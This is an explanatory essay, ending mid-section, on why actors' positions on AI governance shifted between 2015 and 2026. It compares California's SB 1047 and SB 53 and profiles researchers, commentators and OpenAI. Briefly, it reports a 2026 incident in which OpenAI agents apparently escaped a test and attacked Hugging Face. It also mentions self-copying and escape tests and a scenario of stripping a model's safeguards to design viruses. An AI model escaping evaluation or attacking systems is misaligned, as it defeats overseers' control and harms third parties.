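# Changes of Position on AI Governance, 2015–2026, and Their Causes

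## What counts as a change of position on AI governance, and how can its cause be identified?

AI governance is the body of laws, government orders, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of the debate has been about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Positions have moved a long way. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly asked for government licensing of powerful models. By 2025 the US government was fighting state attempts to regulate such models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the political winds shifted, which describes the change fairly but doesn't explain it.

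A position is what a person or body publicly asks for or does about AI governance. It does not include their private beliefs, which outsiders can only infer.

Four policy ideas come up repeatedly. Licensing means that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Publishing them lets outside researchers inspect the model but also lets people remove its safeguards. Federal preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and that December an executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws. A national project is a government-led or government-controlled effort to build advanced AI, often compared to the Manhattan Project.

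### Two California bills

California is unusually useful for studying changes of position because one legislator, State Senator Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on the same subject in consecutive years. The first, SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. It would have required developers to take reasonable care that their largest models did not cause or enable a "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision. Before training, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build the means to shut the model down. SB 53,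 which Newsom signed in September 2025, also addresses catastrophic risk but drops most of these requirements. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a large developer must publish a safety framework of its own design, follow it, and report serious incidents. A developer can break SB 53 by hiding what it does or departing from its own framework, but releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation, as it could have been under SB 1047.

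| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above the same 10^26 threshold; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
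| Outside checks | Yearly third-party audit | No audit; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Largest fine on a developer | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers able to train a covered model. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models with one seat for the AI industry, but no member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

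### Four kinds of change that look alike

Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google predicted that the state would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, as Local News Matters (2024) reported. A year later, Meta called a new law, SB 53, "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was pleased, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). At least four different things could explain these two apparent conversions, and only one of them is a change of mind about AI.

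Someone's position may change because their belief about risk has changed. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. If Lofgren later said that such evidence now existed, her belief would have changed. The remarks on SB 53 that the press quoted from Meta and OpenAI show no sign of this kind of change. Meta talked about balance, and OpenAI about harmonization with the federal government.

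Alternatively, a person can hold the same belief and pick a different policy. Wiener is the clearest case. Both of his bills address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and model behavior that would be a crime if a human did it, but he switched from liability to transparency after the governor vetoed the first bill. He told a hearing that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill", according to a transcript published by the news organization CalMatters.

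A third possibility is that only the public message changed. OpenAI fits this fairly well, since its tone toward California's bills became friendlier while its request stayed the same. In 2024 it argued that the federal government was the right body to deal with the national security risks in SB 1047, according to *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (Kohler, 2024). In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. In September it praised SB 53 as a path toward harmonization without endorsing it (Fortune, 2025). Meanwhile two trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, urged Newsom to veto SB 53. Lima-Strong notes that their members include some of these same companies, so a company can speak well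 of a bill while its trade association opposes it.

Finally, someone may oppose one bill and support a later one because the bills differ, even though their view has not changed. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, attacked SB 1047 in April 2024 in an email that the economics blog Marginal Revolution printed as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). He objected that the bill made developers guarantee, under penalty of perjury, that a general-purpose tool had no hazardous capability, which he said nobody could do. In September 2025 he gave SB 53 lukewarm approval. This does not show that his view changed, because he had already called transparency about safety plans a good idea, and credited SB 1047 for it, on a podcast about that bill's veto from Lawfare, a legal affairs site. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, by another critic,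 similarly finds SB 53 less objectionable because it lacks the earlier bill's rules of conduct, which no company could comply with.

Someone can oppose one bill and help shape a later one without changing position. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development", chiefly because of its shutdown requirement. She then co-led the working group that Newsom set up after vetoing the bill, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around that group's report. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a news article from September 2025, calls it ironic that the report mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, apart from legal liability. But SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, so Li's stated objection to SB 1047 is consistent with her later work.

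### Four causes and what each predicts

The four candidate causes of a confirmed change of position are new arguments, evidence about AI capabilities, party alignment and commercial interest. Each should leave different traces.

A new argument is a reason the person had not met or had not taken seriously, and it can change their position without any new event. For example, many opponents of regulation want strong evidence of harm before governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to disclose, so a lack of evidence is a reason to require disclosure now. A person who accepted this could switch from opposing all rules to favoring transparency rules, even if no AI system had done anything new. If an argument caused the change, one would expect the person to be able to state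 it, say what it displaced, and apply it to other cases, including awkward ones.

Capability evidence is what AI systems are shown to do in tests, in use or in incidents. If it caused a change of position, the change should follow an event and appear among people who have little else in common. The change should also mostly concern issues related to the evidence. A test showing that models can find software flaws gives someone a reason to worry about cyberattacks, but much less reason to change their view of discrimination in hiring.

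Party alignment means taking a position because one's party or its leaders hold it. If it were the cause, many politicians would change position together soon after a leader did, while the other party kept its position or moved the opposite way. There was little sign of this in California in 2024 and 2025. Nancy Pelosi and Lofgren, both Democrats, criticized a Democrat's bill that a Democratic legislature passed, and SB 53 passed the state Senate 37–0.

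Commercial interest is the gain or loss that a rule would bring to the company or investor taking the position. If it determines a company's position, we would expect the company to support rules it already meets, oppose rules that affect its main product, and change its position when its business changes.

The economic ideas of regulatory capture and information capture help with this last cause. Regulatory capture means that rules end up suiting the companies they bind. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it then works mainly for their benefit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) discusses information capture, a variant in which well-resourced companies gain influence by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can. The researchers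 looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI dockets (proposed rules and requests for information). At equal comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is evidence against one route to capture but doesn't rule out the others, because citation counts don't show whose advice an agency took and miss advice given in private meetings.

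Tran and colleagues also cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. The caution applies to SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". They removed the independent audits planned from 2030 and the protection for contractors who blow the whistle, and cut the maximum fine by 90%, among other changes. The industry clearly influenced the text. But another amendment raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which freed smaller developers from the heavier duties while the largest still had to meet them. That change would be unlikely in a bill written to suit the largest developers.

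The companion idea, "bootleggers and Baptists", comes from a 1983 article of that name by the economist Bruce Yandle in the magazine *Regulation*. Laws that close liquor stores on Sundays have two groups of supporters. Baptists publicly support them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for a day. Politicians get a respectable argument from the Baptists and quiet backing from the bootleggers. Yandle argued that a lot of lasting regulation has both kinds of support. Finding a bootlegger in the coalition therefore doesn't show whether the Baptists are right.

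In AI policy, one company can have both safety and commercial reasons to support a regulation. Anthropic backed SB 53 alongside youth and AI safety groups, and it says it expects serious misuse of AI within a few years. Wiener said in a release on his California State Senate page that, to create a level playing field, the bill "codifies" commitments that labs including Anthropic had already made voluntarily. A company that already pays for safety work gains when its competitors have to pay too. Either motive could lead a company to support the bill, so the endorsement alone can't show how much each one contributed.

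### Five tests

No one test settles a case, but five of them together can narrow it down.

Timing is the easiest test to apply, since it only asks what happened just before the change. The companies' friendly statements about SB 53 came at the end of September 2025. Earlier that month the legislature had dropped the audit requirement, which CSIS says was added only in July. This fits the reading that the companies were reacting to a changed bill. But events in AI are so frequent that timing can support more than one explanation. Wiener's release said the labs' own reports showed worrying jumps in capability, so someone determined to credit capability evidence could find some from the right time.

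A stated reason should at first be taken literally, because it commits the speaker to supporting other measures consistent with it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked for rules rooted in empirical evidence, and Lofgren made a similar complaint in her letter. Casper and colleagues distrust such appeals. They set a passage from Lofgren's letter beside 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 argument against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are uncomfortably similar, but people who are right to wait also ask for evidence, in much the same words. A better check is whether the person then supports measures that would produce the evidence. Someone who opposed SB 1047 for lack of data should support SB 53, which requires companies to disclose data. If they oppose both, lack of data was probably not their reason for opposing SB 1047.

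It also helps to know who is giving the reason. Casper and colleagues found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the for-profit industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The omission doesn't refute the article, but it meant that readers couldn't apply this test properly.

Cost to the actor is the most informative of the five when it is available, because an actor can hold a position that costs nothing for any reason. SB 53 costs the big labs very little because most of them already publish safety policies and model documentation, if inconsistently, and the maximum fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Accepting it is therefore weak evidence of what a company believes. Supporting SB 1047 meant accepting a real liability, since a first violation involving a model at its $100 million threshold could have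 brought a fine of $10 million, not counting any damages.

Comparing actors who have the same evidence but different interests can also help identify causes. The Astral Codex Ten post *SB 1047* describes how AI labs split over the bill in 2024. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic hesitated, then supported it after amendments. All five build large models, so all faced regulation, and all had access to roughly the same public test results. Neither factor alone can explain the split, which leaves some mixture of different beliefs about risk and different commercial positions. The comparison is only approximate, because each lab also sees private results on its own unreleased models.

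The same comparison applies to scientists. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who share a Turing Award for work on deep learning, favored SB 1047, and Li opposed it. Kohler mentions that Li was reportedly developing an AI startup at the time. That does not establish that the startup explains her opposition, since many academics without startups shared her worry about open models.

The last test is whether a position persists after incentives turn against it. Self-interest looks like the better explanation if a company asks for strict rules while it leads the market and drops the request when it falls behind, and belief looks better if it keeps asking after the rules start to hurt it. This test can take years, so recent changes can't be judged by it yet. Ball's support for transparency does reasonably well on a small scale, since he held it while criticizing SB 1047 from outside government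 and repeated something like it after working in the White House. OpenAI's 2023 request for licensing offers a longer record to check.

### An invented example

The following example shows how such tests combine, using numbers that are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a lab calls for new rules, and an observer initially gives a 50% chance to each of two explanations, that the call reflects a belief about risk or that it reflects commercial interest.

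The observer then learns that the rule would hurt the lab's rivals more than the lab itself. Say there is a 0.9 chance of seeing this if interest is the motive. The chance is lower if belief is the motive, but not very low, because sincere people also model rules on their own practices, and their own practices are what their rivals lack. Call it 0.6. The new probability of belief is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%.

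So the most common ground for cynicism about a lab's proposals moves the estimate by only ten points.

Next, the lab accepts a version of the rule that delays its own flagship model. A lab moved by belief might do this with probability 0.4, and a lab moved by interest with probability 0.1. Now

0.4 × 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73%.

The costly act outweighs the suspicious one as evidence, because it is four times as likely if the lab acted from belief as if it acted from interest, whereas the damage to rivals was only one and a half times as likely if the lab acted from interest as if it acted from belief. The strength of the evidence depends on this ratio. An act that both kinds of lab would perform equally often has a ratio of one, so it is not evidence of either motive, however noble it looks.

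The result is also sensitive to how much the lab gave up by accepting the delay. If the flagship was running late anyway, the lab gave up almost nothing, and an interest-driven lab might accept with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The final figure would then fall from 73% to about 47%. The cost test therefore requires some knowledge of the company's actual plans.

The result also depends on the observer's prior, the view held before meeting the evidence. An observer who began with a 20% probability that the motive was belief would end at 40% after both observations, while one who began at 80% would end at about 91%. Both would have updated correctly on the same facts and would still disagree. The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent once the motive is known, and that the lab has only one of the two motives, when a real lab contains hundreds of people and probably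 both motives.

### The problem with famous conversions

Selection bias can also make a cause look more influential than it was. People remember the researcher who recanted and the company that reversed itself, but not those who read the same paper and kept their position. Suppose that a hundred critics of regulation see an alarming test result and six change their minds. A collection of position changes will include only those six, each crediting the test, so the test will look highly persuasive even though 94 of the critics did not change their minds.

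The bias affects the recorded causes of changes as well as their number. People who change position usually give their own account of why, and being persuaded by evidence is a more attractive explanation than a change in their employer's strategy. Changes made for commercial reasons are also less likely to have a public explanation, since companies tend to announce a new position without mentioning the old one.

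The cause of a change in position is easier to identify by comparing those who changed with those who did not. In California, two groups largely kept their positions. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that fought SB 1047, saw some thoughtful provisions in SB 53 but still complained that it regulated how developers build the technology, at the expense of startups. The Chamber of Progress opposed both bills.

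## Why did some researchers and commentators change their minds?

Several people who influence AI policy have explained at length why they changed their minds. Their accounts may be self-serving, but they usually give a date and describe the old view, so readers can check the order of events. Most of these people had by then known the arguments about AI risk for years.

### An old argument without new evidence

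Holden Karnofsky changed his mind before AI systems had done anything very alarming. In 2012 he posted a long critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small research group that had spent a decade arguing that smarter-than-human AI could destroy humanity. One of his main objections was that developers could build AI as a tool instead of an agent. A tool works like a mapping program, which shows a route and leaves the driving to the user, while an agent acts on its own to reach a goal. If tools could do most of what people wanted, much of the danger would disappear.

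Four years later Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a large foundation, and he had given up this view. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) says he had guessed that AI experts "had strong reasons for being unconcerned" and weren't bothering to reply. He thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. Then he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how they received *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. Because of these experiences, he stopped treating the experts' silence as evidence that they had a good answer.

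So he already knew the argument, and no test result or incident made him take it up. His longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes connected changes in his views on AI risk, the effective altruism community, and how much a funder should rely on metrics and "feedback loops" when judging an idea. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, and it included many of the people worried about AI. The connection seems important because work on AI risk in 2016 offered almost nothing to measure. A funder who insisted on quick measurable results would have had trouble supporting it, however good the argument was.

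A less flattering explanation is that Karnofsky was spending more time with people who worried about AI and absorbed their views, as people tend to do. His account doesn't rule this out. In favor of his account, he had stated his old objection publicly and in detail, so it was easy to see what he had abandoned, and his foundation later became one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

### Capabilities that made the old argument urgent

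Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning publicly about the technology he had helped invent. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer believed this. In interviews that month he mentioned a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. He also argued that thousands of copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned, which human brains can't do. He had expected that making computers more like brains would make them better, but he came to suspect that digital systems might already have the better way of learning.

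Hinton already saw the danger in 2015, when he observed in a *New Yorker* article that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect human-level AI for decades. His estimate of when it would arrive later changed much more than his opinion of its consequences.

Hinton's resignation from Google is fairly weak evidence of how strongly he felt about the risks of AI. He said that leaving let him talk about those risks without considering the effect on the company, but he was also 75 and said that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. The change in his forecast matters more, because nobody at Google had an obvious commercial reason to want it.

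The same thing happened to Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, at about the same time, but he wrote more about it. He told TIME in 2023 that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, and that he needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had already been interested in the subject for about a decade, and that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

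In August 2023, Yoshua Bengio tried to explain in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* why he had been slow to take AI's risks seriously. He wrote that for most of his career, AI results had seemed so far from human ability that he didn't think about harmful uses. He now called this "wrong and short-sighted", and thought he had also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman systems. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive had fallen from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. The post began by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

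Bengio also asked why leading researchers who share values and are generally rational disagree so strongly about these risks. He suspected that psychology plays a part, since it is painful to conclude that one's own work may be dangerous. This is plausible and fits his own delay. But people can offer psychological explanations for anyone's position. A critic could equally say that a famous scientist enjoys the importance of having built something dangerous.

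Bengio's policy views changed along with his forecast. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should limit who has access to powerful AI systems. Such limits are hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the strongest models, since nobody can withdraw published weights. His support for SB 1047 a year later was consistent with his testimony.

The change at MIRI was different, because its staff had been making the argument all along. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research into how to make advanced AI safe, but by 2020 its leaders thought their main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. He wrote that researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and that the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers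 more willing to discuss extinction, so governments seemed more likely than before to step in. In section 1's terms, MIRI changed its policy while its belief about the risk hardly changed.

### Noah Smith and the software that writes software

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued in early 2023 that large language models would not destroy the human race. By 2026 he had become much more worried. When readers asked why, he gave two answers in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the first being that his rabbit had been ill and he had written a recent gloomy post in a bad mood. A reader who tracked only his tone would have dated his change of mind to the wrong post and misidentified its cause.

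The second reason was about capability. In 2023 Smith reasoned that a language model could only talk, so it could kill people only by persuading them to destroy themselves or by teaching them how. He now thinks this applied to chatbots but not to language models in general. Code is also a language, and models learn it easily because a computer can check whether a program works. Once models could write and run programs with little supervision, they could affect the world without persuading anyone.

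His 2023 post already listed bioweapons among the ways humanity could die, but his view changed because one obstacle seemed to go away. In the scenario that now worries him most, a terrorist removes the safeguards from a strong model and has it write software to design a hundred lethal viruses, then hack into automated laboratories to make them. He also described a test in which virologists with PhDs scored 22.1% on average on hard laboratory problems in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

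Progress in AI coding supports Smith's fear of AI-assisted hacking better than his fear of designed viruses. He says automation will push humans out of any field where data is plentiful, results are easy to check and there are no physical bottlenecks. Programming meets all three conditions, but making a virus involves physical bottlenecks, and checking a virus design requires experiments. Smith admits that he isn't a biology expert. When he asked GPT-5.2 about this, its answer was that AI does not yet replace experimental validation, and that the chance of catastrophe through one compromised laboratory is low but "not negligible". Smith would reply that laboratories are also becoming automated, and that competition will discourage them from keeping people in the process.

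His views on other scenarios did not change. He still thinks an army of hostile robots is unlikely in the near future, because robots are crude and AI will need people to do physical work for years. He also still expects a truly superhuman AI to prefer cooperation to genocide. He complains that governments are not taking the threat seriously enough but proposes hardly any specific rules, so the post records a change of belief more than a change of position on governance.

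### What moved in Dean Ball's views

Dean Ball, introduced in section 1 as a critic of SB 1047, has written about the same few policy ideas every few months since February 2024, so it is unusually easy to see which of his views changed. In August 2024, as the California legislature was about to vote on the bill, he gave three main objections in *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that the new state regulator would lack expertise and be vulnerable to political pressure, that the bill required developers to meet safety standards that did not exist, and that its liability rules would make it hard to publish the weights of the most capable models.

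Behind these was his belief that "public policy should react to known facts." He conceded that AI might become so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing would be irresponsible, and said that a bill like SB 1047 would then be among the gentlest options. He didn't think AI had reached that point, but he promised to change his view if evidence showed that it had.

The following month, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2025 Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that after using it a little he thought superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was within sight, and that this "changes things significantly". He gave this as one of his reasons for supporting SB 53 after opposing SB 1047. His other reasons were that he and the supporters of SB 1047 had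 come to understand each other better, and that his views had changed in ways unrelated to capabilities.

Of the people discussed here, Ball comes closest to having changed his mind purely because of evidence about AI capabilities. He said beforehand that such evidence would move him, and it arrived almost at once. But the bill had changed too, and SB 53 had none of the liability that he disliked in 2024. The release of o1-preview showed that progress was fast, which mostly bears on when the dangers might arrive, but it did not demonstrate a catastrophic danger. Ball later decided that he had been a little too optimistic about the training method behind o1-preview.

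He also remembers his 2024 position as somewhat milder than what he wrote that year. He told the podcast that by the end he was "moderately opposed" to SB 1047 and could see a plausible case for it. At the time, he called the amended bill fundamentally flawed and ended his essay by repeating his first description of it, as California's effort to strangle AI. People who come to agree more with their old opponents probably tend to remember having disagreed with them less. Anyone who relied on the interview alone would underestimate how much his position had changed.

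Between the two bills, Ball spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the *AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. He used the plan to raise biological and cyber risks, as he has since pointed out. He then returned to commentary and published two long policy essays in Hyperdimensional in 2026. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* came out in February and was about AI systems that help to build their successors. *What Should Be Done* followed at the end of June, after President Trump had signed an order on testing frontier models.

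| | August 2024 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Possible, but not shown to be present | AI has begun to automate AI research, with very uncertain results | The government is right that "something must be done" |
| Outside audits of labs | Perhaps a good idea in the long run | Premature in the California and New York bills, but probably needed within a year or two | Set up over the next 6 to 18 months, with government certifying private auditors |
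| Government safety standards | Against, because no such standards exist | Against for now, because officials could not design them well | Start from the labs' own safety frameworks; undecided on who should write later standards |
| Who should regulate | The federal government | Federal agencies overseeing private auditors | A federal version of the state transparency laws |

Ball's position changed most on audits, which he treated as a distant possibility in August 2024 and had made the center of his program by 2026. He argues that a law requiring companies to publish their accounts would do little good if nobody checked the figures, and he thinks SB 53 has the same flaw because it requires no audits. Critics object that such auditors would only check a company against rules it wrote for itself. Ball accepts this criticism as fair, but answers that nobody yet knows how to write excellent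 safety rules and that auditors working inside the labs would learn enough to improve them.

Ball's timetable also got shorter in 2026. In February he opposed imposing safety standards and thought independent verification would become appropriate over the next year or two. Before Trump signed the order, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, called in the *New York Times* for mandatory audits by independent bodies under government supervision, according to The Week's *AI*. The likely cause is Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that appeared that April, although Ball doesn't say in the June essay that it changed his mind. He credits "the fundamental reality of AI progress" with moving the government.

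### What did not move, and the June 2026 warning

In the "mea culpa" in his June essay, Ball apologized for not countering some of the administration's officials and allies more forcefully when he worked there, but he did not recant his own views. Those officials and allies had spent a year playing down catastrophic risk. He says he had been arguing against their attitude for nearly two years, which would date his own change to the months around o1-preview.

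Ball still opposed requiring government permission to release models. He argued that Trump's order, though officially voluntary, had in practice created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. Officials would keep refusing companies' requests to release models, he said, because they had no standard for judging whether a model was safe. He warned that this would slow the discovery of better safeguards, since developers learn from large-scale use, and would leave the strongest AI to a few already powerful groups, including the government. He wrote that for three years people in AI policy had wanted officials to understand the risks early so that they would not overreact later.

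thezvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed shortly before the signing that the planned system was likely worse than nothing. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superhuman AI much sooner than most people do and is far more pessimistic about it than Ball. Their agreement shows that even people who thought the risk was large could oppose the order.

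Ball also continued to dislike rules aimed at particular models. He opposed SB 1047's training-compute threshold and thinks SB 53 repeats the mistake. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large AI developers instead of specific models or uses. Ball's June essay made the same case and added that future models may update themselves continually, leaving no fixed model to approve.

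Ball also kept his principle about evidence, although the evidence had come closer to meeting his standard. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, raised the objection that a government that waits until it can see the danger may act too late, and that early rules give everyone time to learn. Ball answered that early rules are hard to undo and may lock in a bad arrangement. He said that being 60% or 70% confident in a forecast would not be enough for him to recommend policies affecting many people. This seems to be his main disagreement with many safety advocates, who are willing to act at that level of confidence because the possible loss is so large.

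Ball told the podcast that he entered the field to defend open-weight models because he feared the concentration of power in a few companies, but that in public he mostly talked about innovation because that argument worked better on his audience. He also said he was willing to consider that open models might be a terrible idea. His stated reasons in 2024 were therefore genuine but incomplete, since they largely omitted the one that mattered most to him.

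He accepted a job at OpenAI in June 2026 (Page, 2026: *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). The June essay came out about a week after he announced the move and objects to limits the government had just placed on an OpenAI model, which is an obvious reason for caution. But he had opposed prior approval since 2024 and had been writing about private auditors for 18 months, so the job can't explain where these views came from. In February he also disclosed other interests, including a small equity stake in an AI insurance startup that could benefit from a market in verification. A better test will be whether he keeps asking for strict audits when they become inconvenient for his employer.

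### The letter for a voluntary bill

In 2025 several people who had opposed SB 1047 signed a letter supporting SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that would have set up voluntary testing of AI systems. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* named one of them, Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, an early and outspoken critic of SB 1047. Other signers had not taken part in the debate over that bill.

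The best explanation is that the two bills differed. A company could have ignored SB 813's voluntary program without legal penalty, but not the duties in SB 1047. Hammond had also long been worried about advanced AI. In 2023 he called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", so he didn't need to become more worried to sign.

The letter's signers are also a selected sample. Fathom, a nonprofit that was co-sponsoring the bill, published the letter and presumably looked for former critics because their names would attract attention. The letter shows that some opponents of mandatory rules could accept voluntary ones, but not how many refused to sign or whether the signers would have accepted anything stronger. Ball is affiliated with Fathom, and its preferred design, in which independent private bodies verify safety, is close to the one he favors.

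### When an incident came first

*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) describes how an incident made the risk feel real to its author, who works for an organization focused on AI safety, after years of argument had not. In 2022 the author found the case that AI could cause human extinction "intellectually convincing," but became more skeptical over time. The idea that an AI would decide to break out of a laboratory evaluation seemed ridiculous. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

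This incident persuaded the author because it closely resembled the event the author had dismissed. A new argument might have had less effect, because the author had spent four years getting used to the old ones. The author had previously put the chance of doom at 5% to 15%, admittedly based mostly on feeling, but now regards a serious loss of control as the default outcome if society doesn't respond.

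But the author's policy view barely changed. They had wanted outside regulation of AI companies before the attack and were more confident in that view afterwards, largely because they thought OpenAI had been slow to disclose what happened. Incidents may often make people care more about a position they already hold. A reader replied to the post that a frightening demonstration also shows how powerful the technology is, which can make governments more eager to get it first.

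### People who saw the same evidence and did not move

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has as much expertise as they do. He saw the same systems appear, but in June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He argues that making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world. He often contrasts them with teenagers, who learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

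This explains why ChatGPT did not change LeCun's mind. Hinton and Bengio took its fluency as a sign that human-level AI was closer than they had thought. LeCun considered it progress, but not toward human-level AI, because he thinks language tasks are the wrong test. He could say the same about coding, which impressed Smith so much, since code is also a language.

LeCun's view fits his commercial interests. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company was the most prominent American publisher of open weights, and he left in late 2025 to found a startup that builds the kind of systems he prefers. But he had set out the technical case in a 2022 paper, before ChatGPT and well before the startup. The startup looks more like a result of his belief than its cause, although it now gives him a strong reason to keep that belief.

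Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that language models are unreliable and will not lead to general intelligence without other methods. He nevertheless signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. That May he asked the Senate for a new agency and for safety reviews before companies release AI widely, and he later supported SB 1047. He supports regulation because he thinks careless companies are putting systems they don't understand into wide use. His position never depended on AI being very capable, so better models gave him no reason to change it.

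Marcus and Ball are opposite kinds of counterexample to the common assumption that people come to support regulation when they become impressed by AI. Wiblin suggested to Ball that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is how plausible they find a catastrophic loss of control. But Ball thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity, partly because an AI that wanted power could get more of it by creating wealth than by violence, and he still thought so when he began supporting audits. He supports them because he worries about terrorists using AI, the secrecy of automated research inside labs, and a few companies becoming too powerful.

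According to Ball, Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist whose firm fought SB 1047, blamed the government's 2026 restrictions on the people who had warned about AI. Ball disagrees and thinks the administration would have reacted to models like Mythos regardless of what anyone had written beforehand.

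## Why did OpenAI return to asking for binding rules?

OpenAI asked for strict government control of AI in 2023, argued against it in 2025 and asked for binding rules again in 2026, all under the same chief executive, Sam Altman. But its 2026 request was weaker than its first. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could refuse a developer permission, whereas in 2026 OpenAI wanted mandatory tests, audits and incident reports that would still let the developer decide whether to release a model.

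### From licensing to "disastrous"

In March 2015, several months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence. He thought technology was often over-regulated but made an exception when human survival was at stake. He wanted a new agency, to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do. He suggested that beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers disconnected from any network and have a person approve each step taken by self-improving software. Altman had no AI lab to protect at the time, so commercial interest explains little of his position.

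In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus made the request described in section 2.

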